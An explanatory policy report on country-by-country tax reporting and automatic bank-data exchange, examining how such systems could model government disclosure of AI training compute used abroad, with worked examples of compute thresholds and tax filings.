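# Country-by-country tax reporting and automatic information exchange as a model for disclosing AI computing used abroad

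## Why might a government need reports on AI computing used abroad?

Country-by-country reporting is a tax rule that requires a large multinational company to file a single table each year showing its revenue, profit, tax, staff and assets in every country where it operates. The company files the table with its home country's tax authority, which passes it on to the authorities of the other countries. Tax officials call this automatic exchange, meaning that governments send each other a whole class of records on a schedule, without anyone having to request a particular file. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, drew up the standard as part of a project against corporate tax avoidance, and it covers financial years from 2016.

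AI developers do some of the computing for their models outside their home countries. A government that wants to know how much could, in principle, adapt country-by-country tax reporting and ask each developer for a compute report, a table of its AI computing in each country. No government is known to collect such reports.

### What one tax authority can see

A multinational is usually a set of legally separate companies, each registered and taxed separately, under the control of one company at the top. Under the model law in the OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting Implementation Package* (2015), companies belong to the same group if ownership or control ties them so closely that accounting rules require consolidated financial statements. The group is multinational if its members are tax residents of at least two countries, or if a member resident in one country pays tax on a branch in another.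 The ultimate parent is the company at the top, which no other company in the group owns or controls.

A tax authority receives returns from the companies in its own country but learns much less about their sister companies abroad. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2017), a handbook for tax officials, describes the limits of their other sources. Published group accounts often give results only for key markets or broad regions, which is little help to a country where the group does modest business. A local subsidiary may be unable to get figures about the rest of the group. The authority in the parent's country learns more if it has a good relationship with head office. But shortly before the first country-by-country reports arrived, the OECD thought it highly unlikely that any authority was already receiving a breakdown by country and by company, which the ultimate parent is usually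 in the best position to supply.

Profit shifting means recording profit in a low-tax country when the activity that earned it took place elsewhere. Suppose a subsidiary in country A earns $100 million from selling software, and a sister company in country B, where the tax rate is close to zero, owns the patents. The subsidiary pays its sister an $80 million royalty, deducts it, and declares a profit of $20 million. Country A's tax authority sees a business expense, but whether $80 million is a fair price depends largely on facts in country B, such as whether the sister company employs any engineers or has only a mailbox and a bank account.

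Most profit-shifting arrangements are legal, according to the OECD's *Base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS)* page. It puts the cost to governments at $100–240 billion a year, or 4–10% of the world's corporate income tax revenue, an estimate that dates from the 2010s. The OECD's *Ending offshore profit shifting* blames outdated tax rules that countries had coordinated poorly, so better information alone could not have solved the problem. But according to the OECD's *Country-by-country reporting for tax purposes*, a lack of good data also made it hard for officials to assess the prices that linked companies charged each other, and even harder to conduct audits.

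### Where AI training takes place

Training adjusts an AI model's numerical parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model performs well on its data. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for months. The chips are housed in data centres, which supply electricity and cooling. Some developers own their data centres, while others rent computing from a cloud company. When a developer rents, the chips' owner and user are different firms and may have headquarters in different countries. Ownership and use differ enough that the research group Epoch AI publishes separate estimates for each. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the computing that OpenAI and four other leading developers use, whoever owns it.

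More AI data centers are being built abroad. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes how American developers wait years for a grid connection in some places and face local opposition that has led to county moratoriums on new construction. Other governments offer abundant energy, quick permits and subsidies. Training is also easier to move than answering users' questions, which benefits from being near the users.

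A data centre abroad operates under the law of the host country. The host government may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change its operations, and it gains some leverage over a developer that has come to depend on the site. Data centres abroad also face physical risks. Iranian drone strikes in March 2026 damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East. For these security reasons, a government might want to know where its developers do their computing, even if it had no rules on AI training. Brookings treats the question of which work should go to which country as open.

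### Measuring a training run

Regulators measure a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into the model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed has a confusingly similar unit, FLOP per second, and the two relate as distance does to speed. The formula is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

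Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models.

For many language models, a second method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (fragments of text) and then by six. The two methods rarely differ by more than a factor of two. Erben and colleagues mostly prefer the chip-based method for regulation because it does not require developers to reveal a model's design or the size of its training data. It also suits cross-border reporting because the company that runs the data centre knows how many chips it supplied and for how long.

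The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models count only some of a developer's computing towards the total. They include later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and keeps the best ten, it counts the computing for all 100. The guidelines exclude safety testing and failed experiments. Providers may choose how to estimate the total, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%.

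These totals matter because some AI laws use thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a fixed value and gives developers above it more scrutiny. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's law on frontier models. Training compute appeals to legislators because developers can estimate it before a model exists and because it roughly tracks cost and capability. However, it is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a developer can get strong results from a smaller training run by letting the finished model compute for longer on each question, and the thresholds in the EU's law and in a revoked US executive order don't count that computing.

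### One training run in four countries

Take a developer that trains a model on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 100 days. A hundred days are 8.64 million seconds, so the run uses

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The case is hypothetical, but its inputs are realistic. Nvidia's H100 chip has about that peak speed, training runs for leading models tend to last two to four months, and xAI had 100,000 H100s at a single site by July 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though newer models may well have used more.

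If the developer instead split the run equally among data centres in four countries, each country would host 25,000 chips and about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the computing. The run would stay below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in every country if each counted only the computing within its borders, but one authority counting the whole group's computing would find about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times the threshold.

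The result depends on the numbers, and utilisation matters most because outsiders find it hard to observe:

| Utilisation | Whole run | Each of four countries | Does a country's share exceed 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 40% | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 60% | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Even the 40% case is close to the threshold. With the error margin that the European Commission allows, the true figure behind an estimate of 8.6 × 10²⁵ could be 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. A lower threshold makes splitting much harder. The developer would need 35 countries to stay under 10²⁵ in each one.

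Coordinating one training run across distant sites is technically difficult, and a developer has simpler ways to get a similar result. It could do the main training in one country, generate synthetic data in another and fine-tune the model in a third. All of this computing can count towards the model's total, but no host country has all of it. The developer could also do everything in a single foreign country. The home regulator, meaning the authority in the country of the developer's ultimate parent company, would then find no training in its domestic data centres.

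Developers cannot escape the EU's and California's current laws by moving computing abroad, because both apply their thresholds to the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should generally count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, and its definition of a frontier model does not mention location. An honest developer subject to either law would therefore have to count the full 3.5 × 10²⁶.

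*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. It names spreading training across reporting boundaries as one way to get around these regimes. If the developer in the example declared 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a regulator with records from only one of the four countries would find nothing in them to contradict that figure.

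### Reports by the group and reports by others

Tax authorities get information about activity abroad in two ways. In a country-by-country report, a multinational group reports on itself. The Common Reporting Standard, the OECD's system for bank accounts, relies on third-party reports. A bank reports the accounts that foreign residents hold with it, and its government sends the data to the countries where those customers live. Governments exchange both kinds of data in much the same way. The OECD took most of the wording for its multilateral agreement on exchanging country-by-country reports from the agreement for bank data.

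A report's usefulness depends heavily on who files it. The ultimate parent company knows about the whole group, but it also has the most to gain from presenting the group favorably. A bank has less reason to distort the figures, since the tax at stake is its customer's, but it knows only about the accounts it holds.

The same trade-off would apply to computing. The developer could file a compute report on itself, or the operators, meaning the companies that run data centres or rent out their computing, could report on their customers. In the four-country example, suppose the developer rents from a different operator in each country. Each operator would truthfully report a customer with 25,000 chips. Someone would still have to add up the four reports, which could be difficult if the developer signed each contract through a different subsidiary, because the customer names would not match.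 A list of the group's subsidiaries, which the parent can provide, would solve this. For computing in the developer's own data centres, there may be no outside operator to report it. This suggests dividing the work more than duplicating it, with the parent listing the group's subsidiaries and the operators supplying figures that can be checked against that list.

### Disclosure is a different aim from control

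A reporting duty gives a government information but does not by itself forbid anything or require anyone to ask permission. Tax law is quite strict about how such information may be used. Under the OECD's model law, an authority may use a country-by-country report to judge where the risks lie, but to adjust the prices between linked companies it must investigate rather than rely on the report.

Proposals for AI often combine disclosure with licensing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require companies to notify the government before a large training run and to report large foreign cloud computing jobs. It would also authorise only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them, and distinguishes thresholds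 above which training is illegal from those above which it requires a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight give numerical thresholds. Judged by total operations alone, the 3.5 × 10²⁶ run would be illegal under two of them, which ban training above 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The other two ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and would subject the run to licensing or monitoring.

Under a rule that required only disclosure, the same training run would be legal at any size, and the developer would only have to report it. This is a much smaller demand than a cap or a licensing requirement, though companies and host countries may not see it that way. A government would need figures of this kind before it could cap or license training, so some companies and host countries will suspect that a reporting duty is the first step towards a limit.

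## What does a multinational report to tax authorities, and how does the report reach other countries?

Country-by-country reporting began in 2003, when campaigners linked to the Tax Justice Network, which opposes tax avoidance, proposed an accounting standard that would let readers reconcile a multinational's figures across countries. Many considered the idea utopian, and it made little progress for a decade. In 2013 the leaders of the G8 countries called on the OECD to develop a common template for multinationals to report to tax authorities. The same year, the OECD and G20 countries adopted an action plan on base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS). Action 13 of the plan dealt with the records that multinationals keep on prices charged within the group. The OECD published a template in September 2014 and the final Action 13 report in October 2015. Under Action 13, only tax authorities receive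 the figures, in confidence, whereas the proposed accounting standard would have shown them to anyone who read the accounts.

### What the group files

Action 13 calls for three documents from large groups: a master file covering the whole group, a local file setting out the important transactions of the taxpayer in one country, and a country-by-country report. The OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Transfer Pricing Documentation and Country-by-Country Reporting* (2015) recommends that companies file the first two directly with each country that asks for them. Only the country-by-country report normally reaches other countries through the parent company's country. According to the OECD's *Transfer Pricing Documentation and Country-by-Country Reporting, Action 13* (2015), the documents should help officials decide where to send auditors and what to ask about once an audit begins.

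A multinational group has to file if its consolidated revenue reached €750 million in the previous year. The OECD expected this threshold to exempt 85–90% of multinational groups while still covering groups with about 90% of corporate revenue. It allowed no exemptions for particular industries and no general exemption for investment funds. Countries that don't use the euro may set a roughly equivalent threshold in their own currency, based on January 2015 exchange rates. The United States chose $850 million, according to the IRS's *Form 8975 Instructions including Schedule A*, a guide to the American version of the report.

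The report has three tables. The first has a row for each country, with ten figures in each row. Take an invented software group that extends the royalty example from the previous section, with larger figures and a parent company in the home country, where most of the engineers work. As before, the subsidiary in country A pays a royalty to the patent owner in low-tax country B. With rows and columns swapped to fit the page, the group's first table might look like this:

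| € million, except employees | Home country | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from unrelated parties | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Revenue from related parties | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Total revenue | 700 | 300 | 200 |
| Profit or loss before income tax | 80 | 20 | 195 |
| Income tax paid (cash) | 22 | 5 | 2 |
| Income tax accrued, current year | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Stated capital | 100 | 10 | 1 |
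| Accumulated earnings | 350 | 30 | 900 |
| Number of employees | 3,000 | 500 | 5 |
| Tangible assets other than cash and cash equivalents | 400 | 50 | 1 |

Related parties are the other companies in the group. Tax accrued is the tax on this year's profit, whether or not the group has paid it. Tax paid is the cash that went to tax authorities during the year. The group paid €22 million at home, more than the €20 million accrued, because it also settled a bill from the year before. Stated capital is roughly what shareholders paid the companies for their shares, and accumulated earnings are past profits the companies have kept.

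The last line covers only tangible assets, so the table omits the patents that account for the profit in country B. For an AI developer, the same line would combine the value of any servers it owns with that of its offices and furniture. The line would leave out any cloud computing the developer buys from another company.

The second table lists every company in the group under the country where it is tax resident, and gives the country of legal registration if that is different. For each company, the group ticks one or more of 13 boxes for its main activities. Six boxes cover research and development, buying supplies, making goods, selling them, running the group's administration, and serving outside customers. Four are for companies that lend within the group, provide regulated financial services, sell insurance or own shares in other companies. The other three are for holding or managing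 intellectual property, for dormant companies and for anything else.

Better Regulation's *Template for the country-by-country report*, a copy of the EU's instructions, assigns a branch's figures to the country where the branch is located, even if the company that owns it is resident elsewhere. The standard file format has a country code, X5, for companies that are not tax resident anywhere and for their income.

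In the third table, the group explains its figures in free text. The explanation is needed because the standard lets groups choose where their data comes from. They may use the accounts they consolidate, each company's statutory accounts, regulatory statements or internal management accounts, as long as they keep to the same source from year to year. Two groups that follow the rules can therefore report figures that aren't quite comparable.

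The figures also don't add up to the group's published revenue. Under the OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024), groups normally add together the separate companies' accounts without cancelling out payments between them. The invented group's revenue line sums to €1,200 million, although customers paid it only €1,000 million, because the total also includes the €200 million royalty paid between group companies. The threshold test uses the consolidated revenue of €1,000 million.

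### What an official in country A can infer

Before the report arrives, a tax official in country A knows that the local subsidiary made a profit of €20 million and deducted a €200 million royalty. The report adds figures for the rest of the group. Country B has two-thirds of the group's profit and five of its 3,505 employees. Profit per employee is €39 million there, compared with €40,000 in country A and about €27,000 in the group's home country. The company in B pays tax of about 1% of its profit, while the companies in the other two countries pay 25%.

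The report also shows that all of B's revenue comes from inside the group, so B has no outside customers. Its accumulated earnings equal more than four years of profit at the current rate, which suggests a long-standing arrangement. In the second table, the group has ticked "holding or managing intellectual property" for the company in B but not "research and development". A reasonable official would suspect that people elsewhere developed the patents and that the royalty moves profit away from where those people work.

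The official can't tell from the report who paid B the €200 million, because the table doesn't match payers with recipients. The line for B would look the same if the royalties had come from the home country. Here the official can find out from the local file, which covers the subsidiary's own transactions. The payments would be harder to trace if the group had 40 subsidiaries paying royalties to B, because each country's local file would show only one of them.

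The official also cannot tell whether €200 million is a fair price. The company in B may have bought the patents from an outside inventor for a large sum, in which case five people could legitimately manage them and collect the income. If part of B's €195 million profit were a dividend from another group company, the same profit would appear twice in the table, once where the group earned it and again in B. The OECD was still adding guidance on how to treat such payments in May 2024, eight years after the first reporting period began.

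### Who files, and when a local subsidiary must

The ultimate parent normally files the report with its own country's tax authority within 12 months of the end of the financial year it covers. By the last day of that financial year, each of the other companies in the group tells its local tax authority which company will file and in which country, so that authority can notice if a report doesn't arrive.

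Countries may adapt the details. For example, Viet Nam expects a parent company to prepare its report within 90 days and file it within 15 working days of a request, according to the OECD's *Country-specific information on Country-by-Country reporting implementation*. The OECD's model law contains no penalties because the OECD assumes countries will extend their existing penalties for poor pricing records. The directive that wrote the standard into EU law (European Union, 2016) requires member states to set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

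Sometimes the parent's country doesn't collect the report or doesn't share it. Country A may then require the local subsidiary to file a report on the whole group, but only if one of these conditions holds:

- The ultimate parent has no obligation to file a country-by-country report in its own country.
- The parent's country and country A have a treaty or other agreement that allows automatic exchange of tax information, but by the filing deadline they have no competent authority agreement in effect for these reports.
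- The parent's country has such an agreement in effect with country A but has suspended exchange for reasons that the agreement doesn't permit, or has persistently failed to send reports in its possession. Country A's tax authority must also have notified the subsidiary of this "systemic failure".

These conditions are narrower than they look. Suppose an American group's revenue is $840 million, which is below the US threshold. At an exchange rate of $1.10 to the euro, that is €764 million, which country A might consider large enough to require a report. But country A can't demand one from the group's local subsidiary, because the US exemption follows the OECD standard.

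There is a more serious gap if country A and the parent's country have no agreement of any kind on exchanging tax information. Country A then can't get the report from the parent's government. If that government requires the report, none of the three conditions applies, so under the standard country A may not demand it from the local subsidiary either.

Under local filing, the invented group might face 30 separate demands for its report if its home country had no filing law and it had subsidiaries in 30 countries. It could avoid most of them by appointing a surrogate parent, a group company that files in place of the ultimate parent. If the group chose its Dutch subsidiary, the Netherlands would collect the report and pass it on. The subsidiary in country A would then not have to file, provided that the Netherlands required such reports and had a working exchange agreement with country A,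 and that the group had notified both tax authorities.

A local subsidiary may not have the figures for its foreign sister companies. European Union law requires it to ask the ultimate parent for them. If the parent refuses, the subsidiary files whatever it has and reports the refusal to its government, which informs all the other member states and may still impose a penalty. Requiring the subsidiary to file therefore gives the government a company in its jurisdiction that it can penalize, but doesn't guarantee a complete report.

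Reports that subsidiaries file locally generally stay in the country that collected them. The OECD advises against exchanging them automatically because several reports on the same group could overwhelm and confuse tax authorities. EU countries, however, share these reports with one another. A group may choose one of its EU subsidiaries to file for all of them, but only if that subsidiary has the full information.

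### From one government to another

A government needs legal authority to hand a taxpayer's records to another country. That authority comes mainly from the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, a multilateral treaty that permits automatic exchange but leaves its members to agree on what they will exchange and how. Two countries can also rely on a bilateral tax treaty or a tax information exchange agreement, which is a treaty that deals only with information.

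The competent authority agreement sets the practical terms. Most countries use a multilateral version, which had 114 signatories as of March 2024, according to the OECD. The United States uses bilateral agreements instead and had more than 41 at that time.

The multilateral agreement takes effect between two signatories only when both have accepted each other and the convention is in effect for both. Before that, each tax authority notifies the OECD's secretariat that its country has a filing law, describes how it will encrypt and send data, and attaches a completed questionnaire on confidentiality. It also names the partners it wants, or declares that it will exchange with all others that submit such a notification. The OECD publishes a list of the active pairs.

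A country can also join as a "non-reciprocal" member, which sends reports but doesn't receive any. This may suit a country that has parent companies to report on but doesn't want other countries' data or can't yet protect it.

In the invented case, the home country's tax authority sees from the report that the group has companies in countries A and B. It sends the report to each of them that has an active agreement with the home country for that year. Each recipient gets the complete report, so an official in country A can see B's five employees. Country A doesn't need an agreement with B to get these figures, and would get them even if B refused to exchange tax information with anyone. A home regulator that collected compute reports from its own developers would similarly have the complete reports before it exchanged anything.

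All the authorities use the same electronic file format, an XML schema, which labels each piece of data so that a computer can recognise it. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting XML Schema* (2017), a guide for tax officials, explains each label. A header gives the sending and receiving countries, the last day of the reporting period and a unique reference number. Every company entry must include the company's name, country and tax identification number, or "NOTIN" if it has none. Addresses are optional, but the OECD strongly recommends them because they help the recipient match a foreign report to companies in its own records. If a compulsory item is missing, the recipient may reject the file.

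Errors that a computer can't catch are harder to find. If officials in country A think that the group has left out a subsidiary, they can notify the home country's tax authority, which should then act under its own law. The officials in country A can't make the parent correct the report. The format also includes a standard message for reporting frequent errors back to the sender. Tax authorities agree among themselves on transmission methods and encryption standards, while EU members use a shared network called CCN.

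The home country must send the report within 15 months of the end of the group's financial year, or 18 months for the first year of exchange. The first exchanges took place in June 2018, a year and a half after the end of 2016. If the invented group's year matches the calendar year, its schedule for 2025 looks like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Financial year ends; subsidiaries have told their tax authorities who will file |
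| 31 December 2026 | Last day for the parent to file |
| 31 March 2027 | Last day for the home country to send the report to country A |

An official in country A might therefore learn about events in January 2025 up to 27 months later. Tax authorities can tolerate this delay because they often audit accounts from several years earlier. It would matter more for AI computing, since a training run of two to four months could be long over, and the model already in use, by the time the report arrived.

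Joining the system can take even longer. In an example from the OECD, a country ratifies the convention in September 2019. The convention enters into force for that country in January 2020 but covers only tax periods from January 2021. Companies then have until the end of 2022 to file for 2021, and the first reports arrive in March or June 2023, more than three years after ratification. If the country declared that it wanted the convention to cover earlier periods, the first reports would arrive by March or June 2020, but only from countries that had made the same declaration.

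### What recipients may do with the report

Countries that receive the reports accept three conditions, including confidentiality and consistency. The confidentiality condition requires them to protect the data by law at least as strongly as the tax convention or a comparable treaty would require. The consistency condition requires them to use the standard template without adding or omitting anything. A country can't, for example, ask for a list of royalty payments as part of the country-by-country report. This rule saves companies from preparing many different versions, but it also prevents a government from filling a gap in the template on its own.

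Under the third condition, appropriate use, tax authorities may use a report to identify risks but may not base a tax adjustment on it alone. They may also use the reports for economic statistics where suitable. Prices inside a group are supposed to resemble those that independent companies would agree on. To judge this, an official must study what each company does, which risks it takes and what comparable firms charge. Country-wide totals contain too little of that information, and in the multilateral agreement the OECD treats them as insufficient, on their own, to establish whether a price is appropriate.

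The rule also prevents countries from dividing a group's profit by formula. In the invented group, country A has about 14% of the employees. If its tax authority claimed the right to tax 14% of the group's €295 million profit, the local subsidiary's taxable profit would rise from €20 million to about €42 million, and the subsidiary would owe another €5.5 million in tax at a 25% rate. The group could ask the two governments to settle the dispute through their treaty procedure, and country A would have to give up the claim.

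Country A may, however, use the same figures as a reason to investigate. Suppose its auditors ask for the royalty contract, interview the managers and find that an independent firm would have paid €150 million to use the patents instead of €200 million. The subsidiary's taxable profit then rises by €50 million, and it owes another €12.5 million in tax. This adjustment is legitimate because it is based on evidence about the price, even though the report prompted the inquiry. If the same profit would then be taxed twice, the governments concerned must consult each other and try to resolve the case.

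This makes the restriction less severe than it first appears, but the tax authority must still pay to prove its case. A large administration can afford economists to analyse patent royalties. A small one with few auditors may get little use from a suspicious table if it lacks the means to investigate.

A country that violates the confidentiality or use rules can lose access to the reports. A partner must first consult it and may then suspend exchange by written notice, with immediate effect. The OECD encourages partners to consider how serious and frequent the violations are, and whether the country has already withdrawn any improper adjustments. The agreement permits such a suspension, so it doesn't count as a systemic failure that would let the suspended country demand the reports from local subsidiaries.

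### Which countries take part

The OECD's Inclusive Framework, a group of countries committed to the BEPS minimum standards, reviews its members' progress every year. Delegates from two OECD working parties check whether each country has the necessary filing law and arrangements for exchange, and whether it keeps reports confidential and uses them properly. The first review, in 2018, covered 95 jurisdictions, a term that includes territories with their own tax systems. The ninth, which the OECD published on 19 October 2026, covered 142.

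In the 2025 round, which also covered 142 jurisdictions, the OECD counted over 120 with filing laws and more than 4,900 bilateral exchange relationships. It concluded that the laws reached almost all multinational groups above the revenue threshold. That is plausible even though about 20 jurisdictions had no such law, because a group normally files where its ultimate parent is, and large parent companies are concentrated in relatively few countries.

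The number of filing laws has grown slowly, from over 110 in 2023 to over 115 in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Over 120 Countries Adopted Tax Transparency Rules, OECD Says* (2025). Exchange relationships have increased faster. The OECD's *Action 13 Country-by-Country Reporting* reports more than 3,300 around the time of the sixth review, and there were more than 4,900 by the eighth.

EY's *OECD releases outcomes of eighth peer review on BEPS Action 13* (2025), a summary by the accounting firm, has more detailed results from the 2025 round:

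| Finding | Jurisdictions, out of 142 |
|---|---|
| Had an agreement for exchanging the reports | 101 |
| Passed a confidentiality assessment without having to draw up an action plan | 107 |
| Gave sufficient assurance that they would use the reports appropriately | 89 |
| Received a recommendation to introduce or complete their filing rules | 22 |

Fifty-eight jurisdictions had at least one outstanding recommendation, counting recommendations from earlier years. EY's list of them includes the United States, China, India and France, so countries with large tax administrations have shortcomings too. Russia and Belarus were not part of the 2025 review, and a country may opt out of review if it has no large parent companies and doesn't want local filing.

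The reviews assess governments much more than companies. A country can have a sound law, active agreements and good data protection while some of its multinationals file inaccurate reports. Outsiders also cannot check part of the result, because the detailed confidentiality assessments contain sensitive information about tax authorities' computer systems and are not published.

### Countries that do not get the reports

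When the OECD released its model law and exchange agreements in 2015, Tax Research UK, a blog that campaigns for tax transparency, accused it of failing poorer countries. The G8 leaders had asked for a template that would help all tax administrations, including those of developing countries, and had spoken of multinationals reporting to tax authorities, in the plural. Under the OECD's system, a group reports to one authority, and the others depend on treaties to get the report. Many developing countries didn't have those treaties. The blog also complained that only the parent company's country would have the right to question the group about its report.

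The last complaint is overstated, since recipients can question a local subsidiary during an audit. But the complaint about treaties is valid, and the restrictions on local filing make the problem worse. Countries with no treaty most need local filing as a fallback, and the standard doesn't let them require it if the parent's country already collects the report.

Reciprocity is another obstacle, because the multilateral agreement only requires a country to send a report if both sides have filing laws in effect for that year. To be entitled to reports, even a poor country with no large multinationals of its own must therefore pass a law requiring parent companies to file them. It must also complete the confidentiality questionnaire and satisfy its partners about data security, and it may have to wait three years after ratifying the convention.

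In its 2015 package, the OECD accepted that developing countries might need support and encouraged governments to expand their networks of agreements. It has since been helping the remaining members finish their laws. Its preference for treaties over direct filing in every country is also defensible, because the reports contain commercially sensitive figures. Under an exchange agreement, governments can punish a leak or misuse by no longer sending reports. If every subsidiary had to file the whole group's report locally, a company would have no comparable protection in a country with weak confidentiality laws.

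By the 2025 review, ten years after the package, the problem had shrunk, but 41 of the 142 jurisdictions still had no agreement to exchange the reports. The 22 that had yet to introduce or finish their filing rules included Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Liberia and Sierra Leone, as well as richer ones such as Kuwait and Brunei. The United Nations' draft *Guide to Increasing Tax Transparency* (2025) lists legal barriers and a lack of staff and resources among the reasons that countries struggle with information exchange in general.

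A country with a suitable treaty can still ask a foreign government about a particular case. The United Nations describes an audit in which the Kenya Revenue Authority suspected that a local company was using a loan from a foreign sister company to shift profit out of Kenya. The authority requested and received the sister company's accounts, tax returns, shareholder lists and board decisions from the other country. It then disallowed the interest deductions and assessed the company for an additional €2.6 million. The Kenyan auditors knew what to request because they had already found the loan. Country-by-country reports are most useful earlier, when officials are choosing which of several hundred companies to audit.

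## Why did governments agree to exchange bank data automatically, and did hidden wealth shrink?

The Kenyan auditors could ask another government for records because they had already found the loan in a local company's books. A person who hides money in a foreign bank account usually leaves no such trace at home. Until the 2010s, tax authorities had to rely mainly on requests to learn about these accounts. Many were in tax havens, low-tax financial centres that kept foreign customers' affairs secret. In *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*, a review for the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, Parrinello (2026) estimates that owners failed to declare more than 90% of their offshore financial wealth.

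### Why exchange on request failed

Suppose a dentist in Denmark had €2 million in a Zurich bank and didn't declare the interest. Danish officials could ask Switzerland about her account only if they already suspected her, and nothing in her Danish records would have made them suspicious. They couldn't ask for a list of all Danish customers either, because the treaties ruled out "fishing expeditions".

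After the 2008 financial crisis, governments tried to make requests for bank data work better. The OECD sorted jurisdictions into black, grey and white lists, as International Tax Review's *Cross-border tax information exchange is a game-changer* recounts, and the G20 countries pressed havens to sign at least 12 treaties each. In *The end of bank secrecy?*, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) studied bank deposits in havens and found that tax evaders mostly moved their money to havens that had no treaty with their own country, rather than bringing it home. The least cooperative havens therefore gained business from those that had signed treaties.

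The European Union had tried a different approach, in which cooperating havens deducted tax from interest paid to EU residents. *Does global financial transparency improve tax compliance in developing countries?* (Johannesen, Larsen and Riedel, 2026) reports that many customers escaped the tax by putting their accounts in the names of shell companies, which exist on paper but do no business. Any replacement would therefore have to deal with shell companies and include nearly all the havens at once.

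### The American law

Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in 2010, a year after the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping Americans hide accounts. The law requires foreign banks to identify customers who are US taxpayers and report their names, taxpayer numbers, account balances and income each year.

Congress could not order a bank in Zurich to report, but it could tax money leaving the United States. Anyone who pays American interest or dividends to a bank that refuses to report must withhold 30%. A bank with $1 billion in American shares and bonds yielding 4% would have $12 million of its $40 million annual income withheld. The rule also covers income the bank collects for its customers, so even customers with nothing to hide would have a reason to leave.

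Many banks couldn't comply without breaking secrecy or data protection laws at home. The United States therefore negotiated intergovernmental agreements, most of them between 2012 and 2014. In the most common type, banks report to their own country's tax authority, which passes the data to the American one. By 2022 the United States had agreements with 113 countries, according to Parrinello. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) notes that almost all financial institutions have agreed to share information with the United States.

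### How the Common Reporting Standard works

The American agreements gave other governments a model. In April 2013 France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom announced a similar exchange among themselves, and in September the G20 endorsed automatic exchange as the global standard. The OECD published the Common Reporting Standard in 2014. The first exchanges took place in 2017, mostly under the same tax convention that governments use for country-by-country reports. Switzerland sent its first data in September 2018 (Meyer 2018, *Those Secret Swiss Bank Accounts Are Not So Secret Anymore*).

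Under the standard, a bank must establish each customer's tax residence. If the dentist opens a new account, she signs a statement of her tax residence and gives her Danish taxpayer number, and the bank checks these against her identity documents. For an existing account, the bank searches its files for signs of foreign residence, such as a Danish address. It then reports her balance, interest, dividends, proceeds from sales and other income to the Swiss tax authority, which forwards the report to Denmark.

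The procedure is longer if the account belongs to a shell company that the dentist owns in the British Virgin Islands. The bank must first decide whether the company is active or passive. An active company gets less than half of its income from sources such as interest, dividends and rent, and less than half of its assets produce such income. The dentist's company owns only an investment portfolio, so it is passive, and the bank must identify its controlling persons, the individuals who ultimately own or control it. Switzerland then sends one report to the British Virgin Islands, where the company is resident, and another to Denmark.

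If the dentist persuades the bank that her company is an active consulting business, only the British Virgin Islands will get a report. She could instead hire an outside manager for the portfolio. The company may then count as a financial institution and have to report on its owner, so she would in effect be reporting on herself.

In 2022, governments used the standard to exchange data on 123 million accounts with almost €12 trillion in assets, according to OECD figures in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2025). Such totals count some accounts more than once because a separate report is filed for each joint owner.

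### Why secrecy jurisdictions joined

Bank secrecy brought tax havens a lot of business, and ending it would bring them no extra tax revenue. But the US law FATCA had already forced havens to change their laws and forced their banks to build systems for identifying American customers. Extending these laws and systems to customers from other countries cost much less than creating new ones, and it became awkward for havens to give data to the United States while refusing it to France or Germany.

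Havens that refused also risked being blacklisted. The EU introduced its own list in 2017, with automatic exchange as one of the criteria. The Global Forum, an international body with more than 170 members, reviews whether countries have suitable laws and apply them.

When havens signed treaties one at a time, deposits moved to those that had not signed, and this competition was the main obstacle. It mattered much less once Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong and the other large centres had all agreed to join. No study cited here separates the effects of these pressures, but the timing suggests that FATCA, the American law, was important, because the G20 adopted the standard while governments were still negotiating agreements under it.

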